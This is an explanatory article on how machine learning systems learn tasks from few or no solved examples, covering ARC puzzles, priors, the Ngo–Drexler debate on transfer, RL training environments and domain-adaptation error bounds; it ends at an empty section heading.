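# Learning tasks with few or no solved examples: generalisation, transfer and the limits of imitation

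## What it means for a task to have few solved examples

In machine learning, programs improve at a task through experience instead of following steps that a programmer wrote out in full. A task is a rule or goal that applies to many inputs. For example, translating English into Welsh is a task, and every English sentence is an input. The experience usually consists of solved examples, each an input paired with a correct solution. The best-known systems had a great many solved examples. AlphaGo, which beat the human champion at the board game Go, learned from about 30 million recorded moves by human experts and then from games against itself.

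A task is data-poor when it has few or no solved examples and more are hard to collect or simulate. *Generalizing from a Few Examples* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) gives drug discovery as a typical case. Chemists want to predict whether a new molecule is toxic, but they have hardly any biological records of that molecule to learn from. By contrast, a board game with three recorded matches is not data-poor if a computer that knows the rules can play a million more overnight.

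A task is called few-shot when the learner sees only a handful of solved examples before doing it, and zero-shot when it sees none. In the zero-shot case, the learner has to get its information in some other form, such as an instruction in words or a description of the thing to recognise. Both cases depend heavily on the learner's prior, meaning what it favours before it sees any examples of the task. A programmer can build a prior in, or the learner can pick one up from earlier tasks.

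### A puzzle with three demonstrations

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that are each a small task with little data. The solver sees a few demonstration pairs, each consisting of an input grid of coloured cells and the output grid that the puzzle's hidden rule produces from it. The solver then gets a test input and has to construct the output grid from scratch, including its height and width. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the current format, in which puzzles have two or more demonstration pairs, with a median of three, and grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, with one of ten values in each cell.

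The solver gets two attempts per test input. One must match the true output exactly, so a grid with a single wrong cell scores nothing, according to the *Official Guide* from ARC Prize, which runs the yearly ARC competition. The 2019 version allowed three attempts, which Chollet thought enough to cover slightly ambiguous puzzles and slips in entering the answer.

People can solve the puzzles. The guide cites a New York University study in which 790 of the 800 public puzzles were each solved by at least one ordinary crowd worker, though the average score on the harder public half was 64.2%. Recent reasoning models have nearly saturated the original set (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, *PotARCin*, 2026), but the puzzles still illustrate the problem well.

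ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* includes a very small task. Numbers stand for colours, 0 stands for an empty cell, and a slash separates the top row from the bottom row.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | 1 0 / 0 0 | 1 1 / 1 1 |
| Demonstration 2 | 0 0 / 4 0 | 4 4 / 4 4 |
| Demonstration 3 | 0 0 / 6 0 | 6 6 / 6 6 |
| Test | 0 0 / 0 8 | ? |

Most people answer at once that the grid fills up with the colour of its one coloured cell, so the output is all eights. That is correct. But other rules fit the three demonstrations just as well:

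| Candidate rule | Fits all three demonstrations | Output for the test input |
|---|---|---|
| Fill the grid with the colour of the coloured cell | yes | 8 8 / 8 8 |
| Fill the grid with the highest number in the left column | yes | 0 0 / 0 0 |
| Give the stored answer for the three known inputs and copy any other input unchanged | yes | 0 0 / 0 8 |
| Fill the grid with the sum of its four numbers | yes | 8 8 / 8 8 |

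The left-column rule works because all three coloured cells happen to be on the left. The stored-answer rule only recalls memorised answers. The sum rule also gets the test right, and would fail only on a grid with two coloured cells, where 1 and 4 would produce a 5 that is not in the input. With no demonstrations, a solver could not work out what to do from the test grid, but one English sentence would be enough to specify the task.

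### Three kinds of novelty

A learner that copes with new things may be coping with very different amounts of newness.

The mildest case is a new input for a known task, such as another photograph for a program trained on many labelled photographs of cats and dogs. Chollet calls success in this case "local generalisation", which by his definition requires training examples that densely sample the source of the new inputs. Inputs from a different source than the training data are out-of-distribution, or OOD. Wang and colleagues mention a program that learns to judge customers' opinions from comments on films and then has to judge comments on household goods. The task is the same, but comments on household goods seldom use words like "gripping", which is praise in a comment on a thriller.

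A new task from a known family is a bigger step. Suppose a system has practised on hundreds of ARC puzzles and is then given one whose rule it has never seen. It can reuse its knowledge of the grid format and its methods for finding shapes and symmetries, but it has to work out the new rule. *A Review of Emerging Research Directions in Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2022) identifies this as the difference between ARC and the other visual-reasoning tests it covers. Those tests split their problems into training and test sets by the attributes of the objects shown, whereas ARC splits them by task, so the solver can learn the skill required for a test puzzle only from that puzzle's few demonstrations.

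In the most extreme case, the task is unlike any the learner has seen. Chollet calls it extreme generalisation when a system handles entirely new tasks, across a wide range of domains, that share only abstract features with those it has met before. In 2019 he thought that humans, and possibly other intelligent species, were the only examples. The term OOD also extends to this case, since a whole task can come from a different source than the training tasks.

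The borders between these cases are not sharp, and where a puzzle falls can depend on who is solving it. The fill puzzle is fairly strange to a person who has never seen ARC, but familiar to a model that has trained on thousands of grid puzzles. A program may also succeed because its author has seen the puzzle and coded the answer, in which case the program's own inexperience proves little. Chollet therefore asks for what he calls developer-aware generalisation, where neither the system nor the people who built it have met the situation before. ARC keeps some of its test puzzles private for this reason.

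### How many wrong rules survive

A learner needs a prior as well as the demonstrations, as the fill puzzle shows. With four positions and nine colours, there are 36 possible 2×2 inputs with exactly one coloured cell. The demonstrations give the outputs for three of them, which leaves 33. If the output is also 2×2, each of those 33 inputs could lead to any of 10⁴ = 10,000 grids, so (10⁴)³³ = 10¹³² different rules for these inputs fit the demonstrations perfectly. One in 10,000 of these rules gives all eights for the test input, and exactly as many give any other answer. Even if 32 more demonstrations covered every input except the test input, every answer to it would still be equally well supported.

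So any learner that gets anywhere has already thrown out nearly all conceivable rules. Suppose, generously, that it has cut the list to the true rule and *N* wrong ones, and that each wrong rule passes a random example with probability *p*. If the examples are independent, a wrong rule passes *k* of them with probability *p*ᵏ, and the expected number of wrong rules still standing is

$$N \times p^k.$$

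If there are *N* = 1,000,000 wrong rules and each example leaves a fraction *p* = 0.1 of them, 100,000 remain after one example, 1,000 after three, and one after six. ARC tasks usually provide three examples.

The value of *p* matters more than it may seem, because the dangerous wrong rules are nearly right and fit most examples.

| *p*, with *N* = 1,000,000 | Left after 3 examples | Left after 6 examples | Examples needed to leave about one |
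|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 125,000 | 15,625 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 729,000 | 531,441 | 131 |

If the coloured cell lands in a random position, the left-column rule passes half the time, so it belongs in the middle row. A realistic list contains wrong rules with different chances of passing, and those most likely to pass soon make up most of the survivors. With 999,000 wrong rules at *p* = 0.1 and 1,000 at *p* = 0.9, about 532 wrong rules survive six examples, and all but one of them come from the group of 1,000.

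Assuming that the demonstrations are independent is also generous. In demonstrations 2 and 3 the coloured cell sits in the same corner, so the third demonstration eliminates only those rules that treat colours 4 and 6 differently. A designer who picks contrasting examples can do much better than the formula suggests. For example, one demonstration with the coloured cell on the right would have ruled out the left-column rule.

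Statistics has a standard way to put this. Write *R*(*h*) for the average error of a rule *h* over all inputs the task can produce, and *R*ᵢ(*h*) for its average error on the *I* examples in hand. The learner can compute only the second and hopes that it is close to the first. For the left-column rule, *R*ᵢ is 0 on the three demonstrations while *R* is one half. Wang and colleagues regard this unreliability of the best-fitting rule as the core problem of few-shot learning, and they split the resulting error in two:

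$$\mathbb{E}[R(h_I) - R(\hat h)] = \mathbb{E}[R(h^*) - R(\hat h)] + \mathbb{E}[R(h_I) - R(h^*)]$$

Here ĥ is the best rule of all, *h*\* is the best rule on the learner's list, and *h*ᵢ is the rule on the list that fits the examples best. The first term on the right is the error from leaving the true rule off the list, and the second is the error from choosing a rule based on few examples. A longer list tends to lower the first and raise the second, so shortening the list doesn't solve the problem by itself. Three examples will usually be enough to choose among ten candidate rules, but only if the true rule is one of them.

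### What the prior has to do

When several rules fit every demonstration, the only basis for choosing between them is their prior probabilities. If each rule either fits the demonstrations or fails, Bayes' rule (the formula for updating probabilities on evidence) sets the probability of the rules that fail to zero and scales up the prior probabilities of the rest so that they sum to one.

Even a weak prior preference for the true rule can let a learner identify it from a few examples. If the learner in the example above starts with equal weight on all 1,000,001 rules, the true one has a probability of about one in a thousand after three examples at *p* = 0.1. If it instead starts with 1% on the true rule and spreads the other 99% evenly over the million wrong ones, the wrong rules keep 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.001, of the original weight after the same three examples. The true rule keeps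 its 0.01, so its probability rises to 91%.

By the same arithmetic, a learner that begins with twice as much weight on the left-column rule as on the true one still has that two-to-one preference after the third demonstration, because both rules fit all three. It might still solve the task by submitting the all-zero grid first and the all-eight grid second, but two attempts can cover only two possible answers.

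Prior knowledge can also change the other quantities in the calculation. Wang and colleagues sort few-shot methods by whether they use it to add examples, to shorten the list of rules, or to guide the search through the list. If the list is shortened from a million rules to a thousand, three examples narrow it as far as six would have narrowed the original. To add examples, a learner could rotate each demonstration of the fill puzzle by a quarter-turn, input and output together. That would move some coloured cells to the right and rule out the left-column rule. But the rotated examples are valid only if the hidden rule ignores orientation, which the learner must assume from prior knowledge because no demonstration establishes it.

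Chollet, who designed ARC, openly stated the prior he intended, listing four groups of early human knowledge: that the world consists of objects which hold together and persist, that agents pursue goals, that small quantities can be counted and compared, and some basic geometry such as symmetry and containment. Someone who sees the grid as colours won't consider the sum rule, because people don't add colours. A program that reads the grid as integers could consider it. Preferring short rules wouldn't exclude it either, since the programs for finding the highest number in the grid and for summing its numbers are about equally short. Chollet did not expect the simplest program that fits the demonstrations to work reliably on the test.

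Even people who know a puzzle well can disagree about its rule. Beger and colleagues describe puzzle a85d4709, in which each row of a 3×3 grid has one grey cell whose position determines the row's colour. Researchers on two projects wrote programs to generate more examples of it. One program kept the 3×3 grids, while the other allowed grids of varying width, divided each row into three regions, and coloured the row according to which region contained the one cell that differed from the rest. Both rules fit the demonstrations, although a solver would have little reason to think of the second.

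Models sometimes infer a rule that fits the solved examples but isn't the intended one. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave three models 480 simple ARC-style puzzles and asked for the rule as well as the output grid. In one puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 proposed finding the rarest values, sorting them and returning the second smallest, which fitted the demonstrations and happened to give the right answer. In another, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke ties between shapes by the numerical code of their colours, and its output was wrong. About 27% of the correct outputs from OpenAI's o3 came with an unintended or incorrect rule, against about 7% for human participants. The human figure is less certain than it appears, because about 19% of the rules behind people's correct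 outputs were missing or too unclear to classify. People also saw the puzzles as pictures while the models read them as numbers, which may account for part of the gap.

More examples would remove most of these rivals, if they were available. *ARC-GEN* (Moffitt, 2025) describes a contest for the shortest programs that solve the 400 public training puzzles. Moffitt expected many contestants to store the known output grids inside their programs, so he generated hundreds of further examples per puzzle, 100,000 in all, and required every program to pass them. This method works well for checking a program but doesn't help a solver, because Moffitt had to know each puzzle's rule before he could write the code that generates its examples.

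A learner facing a new puzzle has to find the missing information elsewhere. It may have trained on many other tasks and learned which kinds of rule are common; any improvement this training brings on the new task is called transfer. If the learner is a language model, the examples in its prompt may be enough for it to recall or construct a suitable rule without any change to the model. It can also train further on the puzzle's demonstrations or search through candidate rules. A person can show how to solve such puzzles step by step, which gives the learner more information than finished grids do. Where nobody can supply solutions but a program can check them, the learner can try things and receive a reward for what works. It may also already have the skills it needs and only have to combine them. The fill puzzle, for example, requires finding the one coloured cell and then filling a grid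 with a colour.

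## The argument that data-poor tasks need general skills

Some data-poor tasks are whole jobs rather than short puzzles like those in ARC. In his 2020 report *AGI Safety from First Principles*, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, argued that AI systems would first master such jobs by using skills they had learned on other tasks. He uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that performs about as well as humans on a wide range of tasks.

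Ngo contrasts two approaches. In the task-based approach, developers optimise a system separately for each task. He compares this to electricity, a powerful and general technology that people still have to adapt to each use. The programs that mastered StarCraft, Dota and Go fit this approach, because each was good only at a game it had played a great deal. In the generalisation-based approach, a system copes with a new task after little or no training on it by reusing what it learned elsewhere. Ngo's example is GPT-2, an OpenAI language model that learned to predict the next word of a text and then achieved record results on many other language tasks without training specifically for them.

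### The chief executive

Ngo expected the task-based approach to achieve a lot wherever developers can gather a lot of data. He was confident that it would produce superhuman self-driving cars first, and he thought it might automate most tasks in medicine, law and mathematics.

Ngo's example of a job that an AI system could not learn by practising it directly is running a company. A chief executive sets the company's direction, chooses whom to hire and writes speeches. Doing these well depends on the industry, the company's size and culture, its competitors, its relations with governments, and how all of these will change over decades. Ngo thought so much context would be nearly impossible to simulate, so an AI system could not practise on millions of artificial companies as AlphaGo practised on games against itself. Real executives are also scarce, whereas reinforcement learning, in which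 a system tries things and receives rewards for what works, often takes billions of steps even on much simpler tasks.

He thought direct training might eventually work, given an enormous research effort and help from other AI systems. But he expected developers to find well before then that skills learned on data-rich tasks carried over to data-poor ones. For example, an agent that learned to follow instructions in a simulated world might pick up enough planning and learning ability to adapt quickly to real work. His claim is about which approach will work first, which is weaker than claiming that only systems with general skills can ever do data-poor tasks.

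Ngo cited humans as evidence that skills can carry over this far. Evolution equipped humans to learn quickly, to use their senses and bodies, and to deal with one another. In childhood, they also learn language and how society works. Almost none of this learning happened on the tasks adults do for a living. Ngo emphasised abstraction, the ability to extract the structure that different situations share, because it saves people from learning about each situation separately. Human intelligence might have needed some special feature of our ancestors' lives, such as a social arms race, but he thought developers could recreate most such features in training.

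Ngo also concedes that the two approaches lie on a spectrum, because people can define the boundaries between tasks differently. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, trained against itself and then played opponents with other styles, which could count as one task or as two tasks with transfer between them. The concession does little to weaken his argument, since running a company is very different from following instructions in a simulated world, however one defines the boundaries.

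### Whether scarce data imply transfer

Even the full records of 500 executives, each marked as a success or a failure, might not be enough to learn how to run a company. If a million wrong rules for running a company each passed a random example 90% of the time, 500 independent examples would eliminate practically all of them. But if each rule went wrong in only one case in a hundred, it would take about 1,375 examples to cut the million down to one. Both calculations assume that the marks are reliable. A company can prosper under a bad strategy because its rivals did worse, so some of the marks would eliminate good rules and keep bad ones.

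Whether an executive succeeds or fails also reveals little about which decisions mattered. A yes-or-no verdict on a five-year tenure carries at most one bit of information. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that switching from next-word prediction to reinforcement learning reduces how much a language model can learn per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. This supports Ngo's point about the number of executives when the learning is from outcomes.

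The argument would be weaker if a learner could study everything the executives did, since one tenure contains thousands of decisions. Tom Reed argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that records of such work mostly do not exist. Programmers leave behind the code itself, but for most other work the internet holds only descriptions and advice. Reed compares training on these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He also doubts that simulation can replace the missing records, because whether a product is good depends on the choices of customers who have not yet seen it.

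Reed accepts Ngo's premises about data and uses managing a large company as one of his own examples. But he thinks AI systems become good at what they get to practise, so he concludes that they will learn most jobs only after companies deploy them throughout the economy and collect the results. If he is right, direct training is hard and transfer doesn't make up for the shortage of data. The shortage shows only that direct training is difficult, so Ngo needs separate evidence that transfer works.

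Humans provide some of that evidence, since people run companies without having run thousands of them before. But executives usually have decades of experience in related jobs, and Reed makes a similar point about law, where everyone expects a senior partner to beat a trainee. The human case shows that distant transfer is possible for at least one kind of learner, but not how much of an executive's skill comes from such transfer or whether current training methods would produce it in a machine.

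Ngo's premise about simulation is also in tension with his remedy. He suggests that an agent could learn useful skills in a simulated world very different from the real one. If so, a crude simulation of a company should teach useful skills too. The difficulty of simulating a company accurately rules out direct training only if skills transfer poorly, and in that case his remedy would also work less well. His argument still supports the more modest point that easier tasks may teach the same skills with fewer resources.

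Ngo has since acknowledged a reason for caution in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*. AI systems solved several of the field's "grand challenges", including chess, with far less generality than people had expected to need. Chess is data-rich, so this doesn't refute his argument about executives. But it does show that people tend to overestimate how much general intelligence a task requires, and that a narrow solution can be hard to imagine until someone finds it.

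When Daniel Filan asked about general intelligence in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo answered that a system in a narrow domain can get by on memorised rules of thumb, but one that has little data, must handle many environments or must act over long periods needs to get more out of less. That fits the need for a good prior, but a prior can be good without being general. A built-in preference for the fill puzzle's rule, for example, would solve that puzzle but be useless for anything else.

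### Many specialised services

A year before Ngo's report, Eric Drexler (2019) proposed a different route in *Reframing Superintelligence*, which he calls comprehensive AI services. Each service performs a bounded task, such as translating a text or recognising speech. Some services coordinate others, and some develop new services when a new task comes up. Together they could eventually cover every task that people want done, without any single system that can do everything.

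On this view, developers can handle the chief-executive case by dividing the job into smaller tasks. Few people run companies, but companies hire staff, forecast sales, review contracts and draft speeches all the time. Developers could train a service for each of these tasks on plentiful data and add another to coordinate them. Drexler holds that the structure of real tasks favours dividing them finely, and that focused competencies are the best building blocks for broad ones. He also expects senior people to keep making the strategic decisions, the part of the job with the least data, because a system that can make excellent decisions could offer them excellent options instead.

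Drexler's account also weakens the premise that these tasks offer few examples. A human executive learns mostly from one career, whereas a developer can pool the experience of every copy of a system. Drexler's example is self-driving cars, whose developers can learn from millions of miles of driving per day. A planning service used by 10,000 companies would give its developer 10,000 sets of results, although the first version would still have to be good enough for companies to use it.

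In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) had already objected that many complex tasks do not divide neatly. While writing those comments, he had to keep an overall impression of the subject in mind, update it constantly and draw on wide background knowledge. He could not see how to assign "understanding the idea" to one service and "writing the essay" to another.

Splitting a data-poor job into data-rich parts works to the extent that the right choice in each part doesn't depend on the other parts. Suppose a job involves five decisions, each of which can arise in ten different situations. If the right choice in each decision depends only on its own situation, 50 examples can cover every case. If each choice depends on all five situations together, there are 10⁵ = 100,000 combinations, and having plenty of examples of each separate decision doesn't help much. The executive's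 role, as Ngo describes it, is closer to the second case, because every task depends on the wider state of the company and the world.

Ngo also objected that people use mostly the same mental faculties for all their tasks, so it may be more efficient to build those faculties once, in one system, than to repeat them in every service. He added that whatever combines the services to perform a new task would itself need a broad understanding of the world. He accepted that a general system could have internal parts, but objected to requiring people to specify or at least understand the division of labour, because training a whole system at once tends to produce better divisions. Even so, he agreed that AI services would probably replace humans at most intellectually difficult jobs well before any single system surpassed people at nearly everything.

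The service that develops new services raises a similar difficulty. If it can produce a competent service for a task with only three examples, the other information the task requires must come from a source other than those examples. Chollet's developer-aware generalisation counts a developer's knowledge as part of what needs explaining, and the same reasoning applies when the developer is a machine. A set of narrow services may therefore still depend on general skill in the people or systems that build them.

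Later developments raised problems for both men's views. *Reframing Superintelligence* came out just before GPT-2 and gave the impression that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task. About four years later, *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* criticised it for neglecting foundation models, large models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. In the discussion below the post, its author conceded that the generality of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, counted against Drexler, but maintained that GPT-4 was still a bounded service of the kind Drexler had described.

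Both assessments can be right, because Ngo and Drexler were partly answering different questions. Ngo asked where a system's skill comes from, and Drexler asked how people organise and use AI systems. Drexler expected a translation service to improve with knowledge of history, chemistry and engineering, so a service with a narrow job can still rely on broad learning. His reply undermines Ngo's conclusion only if AI services can manage without much transfer.

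### Thousands of training environments

The dispute has since moved to how developers train large language models. Developers now commission large numbers of environments, which are software in which a model can act, such as a copy of a travel website or a spreadsheet program. Each task in an environment has an instruction and an automatic grader, whose scores the developers use as rewards. Chris Barber and JS Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people in the business for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, heard that a task typically costs $200 to $2,000. They also cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

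This is the task-based approach on an industrial scale, unless the training produces skills that also work outside the environments. Matthew Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, expect it to produce such skills. They run Mechanize, a company that builds environments and sells them to AI developers. They draw an analogy with GPT-3, the 2020 successor to GPT-2, which learned from so much varied text that it could take on new language tasks after a few examples, often outperforming models that developers had tuned for those tasks. They acknowledge that reinforcement learning currently gives brittle results outside its training settings. They attribute this to too little training on too few kinds of task, and expect that training on thousands of diverse environments would produce models that adapt quickly to new ones.

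Barnett and colleagues measure the shortfall in training tasks by how long people would take to do them. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which at five minutes each would take a person roughly six years without a break. Barnett and colleagues estimate that a model would need tasks equal to about 10,000 years of human work for its reinforcement learning to use as much computing power as the largest developers use on learning from text.

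That is about a billion tasks at five minutes each, or 120,000 if each takes a person a month. Mechanize tells prospective employees that one engineer typically spends about a week creating a task, so creating 120,000 would take some 2,500 working years. Barnett and colleagues therefore propose having models reproduce existing software from a detailed specification, so that a grader can compare the copy's behaviour with the original's. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* lists methods that generate environments automatically from code collections, manuals for software tools, live web pages or even a single written request.

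It is unclear whether this training would be as varied as GPT-3's. GPT-3 learned from text about almost everything. Copying software may teach a model to read instructions carefully and recover from mistakes, but every task is still a software task. Barnett and colleagues doubt that it would make models competent at high-level management, so their forecast, though hopeful, does not extend to Ngo's example of a chief executive.

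In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) reads the same spending as evidence of poor transfer. He argues that people don't practise every program they might use before starting work. In his view, training models on spreadsheets and web browsers in advance is pointless if they will soon learn on the job as people do, and if they won't, AGI is not close. Patel is sceptical of this kind of training but is an investor in Mechanize.

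Patel's best example comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. Part of the biologist's job was to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model to do this. Patel thinks this misses the point that workers are valuable because they don't need a separate training programme for each small task. Each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the next task will be different too, so it would be impractical to build a training programme for every one. He makes a similar point about robots. With very little practice, people can do useful work by operating existing robots remotely, so the hardware is good enough. Yet developers still collect data in a thousand homes to teach robots to fold laundry.

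This is a practical version of the reply to Drexler, because cutting a job into parts doesn't help if every workplace produces new parts and each has only a few examples. It also supports the first half of Ngo's argument, that direct training will not cover many jobs. Ngo expected training on data-rich tasks to supply the missing general skill, but Patel sees little sign of that so far.

The spending has several possible explanations. A developer whose models transferred badly would buy many environments to cover skills one at a time, and so would a developer who believed that variety produces transfer. A developer whose models could already learn on the job might still buy environments for common tools, because training a model once is cheaper than having every customer's copy learn the same thing. Patel accepts this last point for tools such as browsers, but replies that most jobs depend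 on skills specific to one company.

Buyers' requests are more informative, but also mixed. Barber and Denain found growing demand for tasks in particular business programs, which looks like an effort to cover valuable work piece by piece. But one researcher they spoke to wanted tasks that draw on common skills, and the founder of an environment company said that mathematics tasks were easy to make but transferred less well. Weaker transfer would not matter to buyers who cared only about the tasks in the environments.

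Reed takes Mechanize's week-long tasks as a sign that developers are patching one failure at a time. He is unconvinced when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also makes the comparison with early language models. Mechanize does build each task around something that current models get wrong, but some of these failures are quite general. For example, Mechanize describes a model that settles an ambiguity by itself when it should have asked the people affected. Training a model not to do this in one codebase might improve its behaviour in many other settings or only in that codebase, and the way Mechanize builds its tasks doesn't show which.

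A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives another reason to doubt that better environments will bring a sudden jump. AI companies constantly move effort to whatever seems most useful, and the existing rate of progress already reflects this. If so, steady improvement after more environments arrive would be weak evidence for either side.

### Findings that would favour each side

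Researchers could distinguish these positions by measuring performance on tasks left out of training, and how that performance changes as the training becomes more varied.

| Finding | Whom it would favour |
|---|---|
| Training on more kinds of task raises scores on entirely different kinds, and the gains keep growing with variety | Ngo and Barnett and colleagues |
| Gains fade outside the programs and task types used in training, however many of these there are | Patel and Reed, in their view of current methods |
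| Separately trained parts, joined by a simple fixed procedure, do a data-poor job well | Drexler |
| The parts work together only when a broadly capable model directs them | Ngo, in his objection to Drexler |
| Systems become good at a job only after developers collect large amounts of data from its performance | Reed, and Drexler on pooled experience |
| A system learns an unfamiliar job from a few days of ordinary feedback | Ngo, and against Patel if it happens with current methods |

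Ngo allowed that narrow systems could succeed on data-poor tasks, and predicted only that they would usually do so later than general ones. One clear success by a narrow system would therefore refute the claim that such tasks require general skills, but not Ngo's prediction. Testing his prediction requires comparing the two approaches on the same task and accounting for the engineering that went into each.

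The first two findings also depend on what "different" means. *Corecraft* (Mehta, 2026) reports gains on held-out tasks after training in one simulated customer-support business, but a new support request differs much less from the training tasks than a new profession would. AI companies also disclose little about their training data, so a task that looks new to an outside tester may have been in a training environment that the developer bought.

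## Why error rises when the data change

How badly a system copes with new data depends on what has changed since its training. If *x* is an input and *y* its answer, the probability of meeting that pair factors in two ways:

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$$

Here *p*(*x*) is how often each input occurs, and *p*(*y*|*x*) is the rule that connects an input to its answer. In the second form, *p*(*y*) is how often each answer occurs, and *p*(*x*|*y*) is how often each input occurs among those with a given answer. Researchers call the training data the source and the new data the target, and they classify shifts by which of these distributions changes from source to target.

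*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a spam filter that learned from existing users' mail and then has to work for a new user.

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule stays the same. Suppose the new user is a doctor. Her mail is full of medicine names, which existing users saw mostly in adverts for pills. Everyone would still agree on which of her messages are spam, but the filter learned only an approximation of the rule, mainly from the kinds of message common in training. If it errs on 3% of ordinary messages and 40% of messages about medicines, its overall error rises from 3.4% when 1% of the mail is about medicines to 17.8% when 40% is.

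In label shift, the frequencies of the answers change, but the inputs that go with each answer look the same as before. A spam filter that misses 2% of spam and blocks 10% of ordinary mail has an error rate of 6% when half of all mail is spam. If only 1% of a user's mail is spam, the error rate is 9.9%, and 91% of the blocked messages are ordinary mail. Changing the filter's threshold can reduce this error if someone knows or can estimate the new frequencies.

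In concept shift, the rule for labelling inputs changes. The new user may want the conference invitations that everyone else marked as spam. Training on more of the other users' mail would only increase the probability that the filter assigns to the wrong label.

Real changes often combine these shifts. A learner that acts can also cause a shift when a mistake takes it into situations its training data did not cover.

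### A ceiling on the new error

Ben-David and colleagues derived a limit on how large the target error can be, for tasks with two possible answers. Let *h* be the trained filter and *H* the list of rules from which the learner chose it. Then

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{H\Delta H}(D_S, D_T) + \lambda$$

The left side is the filter's error on the target, and the first term on the right is its error on the source.

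The second term measures how much the source inputs *D*ₛ differ from the target inputs *D*ₜ, counting only differences that change how often two rules on the list *H* disagree. The term is half the divergence *d*, and it equals the largest gap, over all pairs of rules, between how often a pair disagrees on source inputs and how often it disagrees on target inputs. If one pair disagrees on 5% of the existing users' mail and 20% of the new user's, and no other pair has a larger gap, the term is 0.15.

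The last term, λ, concerns the best single rule for both, meaning the rule *g* on the list with the smallest sum of source error and target error. That sum is λ. If *g* errs on 1% of messages in each case, λ is 0.02. For a filter with a source error of 5%, the limit is therefore

$$0.05 + 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.22.$$

The bound follows from adding three inequalities. First, the filter's target error is at most *g*'s target error plus the rate at which the two disagree on target inputs. Second, this rate exceeds their disagreement rate on source inputs by at most half the divergence. Third, their disagreement rate on source inputs is at most the sum of their source errors, because they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong.

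The 22% is an upper bound on the filter's error rate for the new user's messages, so the actual rate could be, for example, 4% or 20%.

Ben-David and colleagues chose this measure of divergence because developers can estimate it from inputs without answers. They can train a second classifier to tell the two sets of mail apart, and if even the best available one does little better than chance, the divergence is small. But the estimate requires a lot of data. The full theorem adds a term for sampling error:

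$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m') + \log(2/\delta)}{m'}}$$

In this term, *m*′ is the number of inputs from each side and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. *d* now stands for the VC dimension of the list, which is the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. With *d* = 10 and δ = 0.05, the term is about 0.57 for 10,000 inputs from each side and 0.07 for a million. With the smaller sample, the term raises a ceiling of 22% to 79%, which is worse than guessing.

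Estimating λ usually requires at least some solved examples from the target, not just inputs (*A survey on domain adaptation theory*, 2020).

### When the rule itself is new

When the inputs change but the correct rule doesn't, λ is small as long as the list contains a rule that works well on both the old and new inputs. When the task changes, λ can be very large even if the inputs stay the same. Suppose the filter gets the same mail but now has to mark the messages that need a reply today. If half the mail is spam and another 10% needs a reply, the two tasks require different answers on 60% of messages. Any single rule is wrong for one of the tasks on each of those messages, so λ is at least 0.6. The divergence is zero, but the ceiling is still at least 65%, which is too high to be a useful guarantee.

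A large λ also means that the old filter will do badly. Since λ is the smallest sum of the two errors for any rule on the list, and the filter is itself on the list, its own two errors must add up to at least λ:

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \ge \lambda - \varepsilon_S(h)$$

A filter with 5% error on the old task must therefore have at least 55% error on the new one. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) likewise concludes that when λ is too large, a classifier trained on the source can never be approximately correct on the target. A learner therefore needs information about the new rule when the task changes, though the old rule may still work when only the inputs are new.

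*Rural Readiness* (2026) points out that a learner with no data from an unrestricted target cannot always have a useful guarantee. It therefore aims only to compete on the target with the rules that do reasonably well on every source.

A few solved examples from the target supply some of the missing information. Ben-David and colleagues analyse a learner that gives weight α to its error on target examples and 1 − α to its error on source examples. This weighted error differs from the target error by at most

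$$(1-\alpha)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{H\Delta H}(D_S, D_T) + \lambda\right).$$

For the new user's spam, equal weights keep the difference below 0.085. For the reply task, the learner would need α = 0.9 to get it down to 0.06, so it would rely almost entirely on its target examples, which are too few to rule out many wrong rules. In tests on judging opinions in text, Ben-David and colleagues found that intermediate weights could beat using only the source, only the target, or all examples counted equally. Old data can thus make up for scarce target examples when the tasks are closely related, but less so as λ grows.

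The boundary between new inputs and new tasks also depends on what the learner receives as input. If each message comes with an instruction, such as "Is this spam?" or "Does this need a reply today?", one rule that uses the instruction can answer both correctly, and λ can be small again. For a language model that takes instructions or demonstrations in its prompt, a new task is therefore a new input. The divergence may then be large instead, because the model may receive instructions very unlike those in its training.

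### Looking for what stays the same

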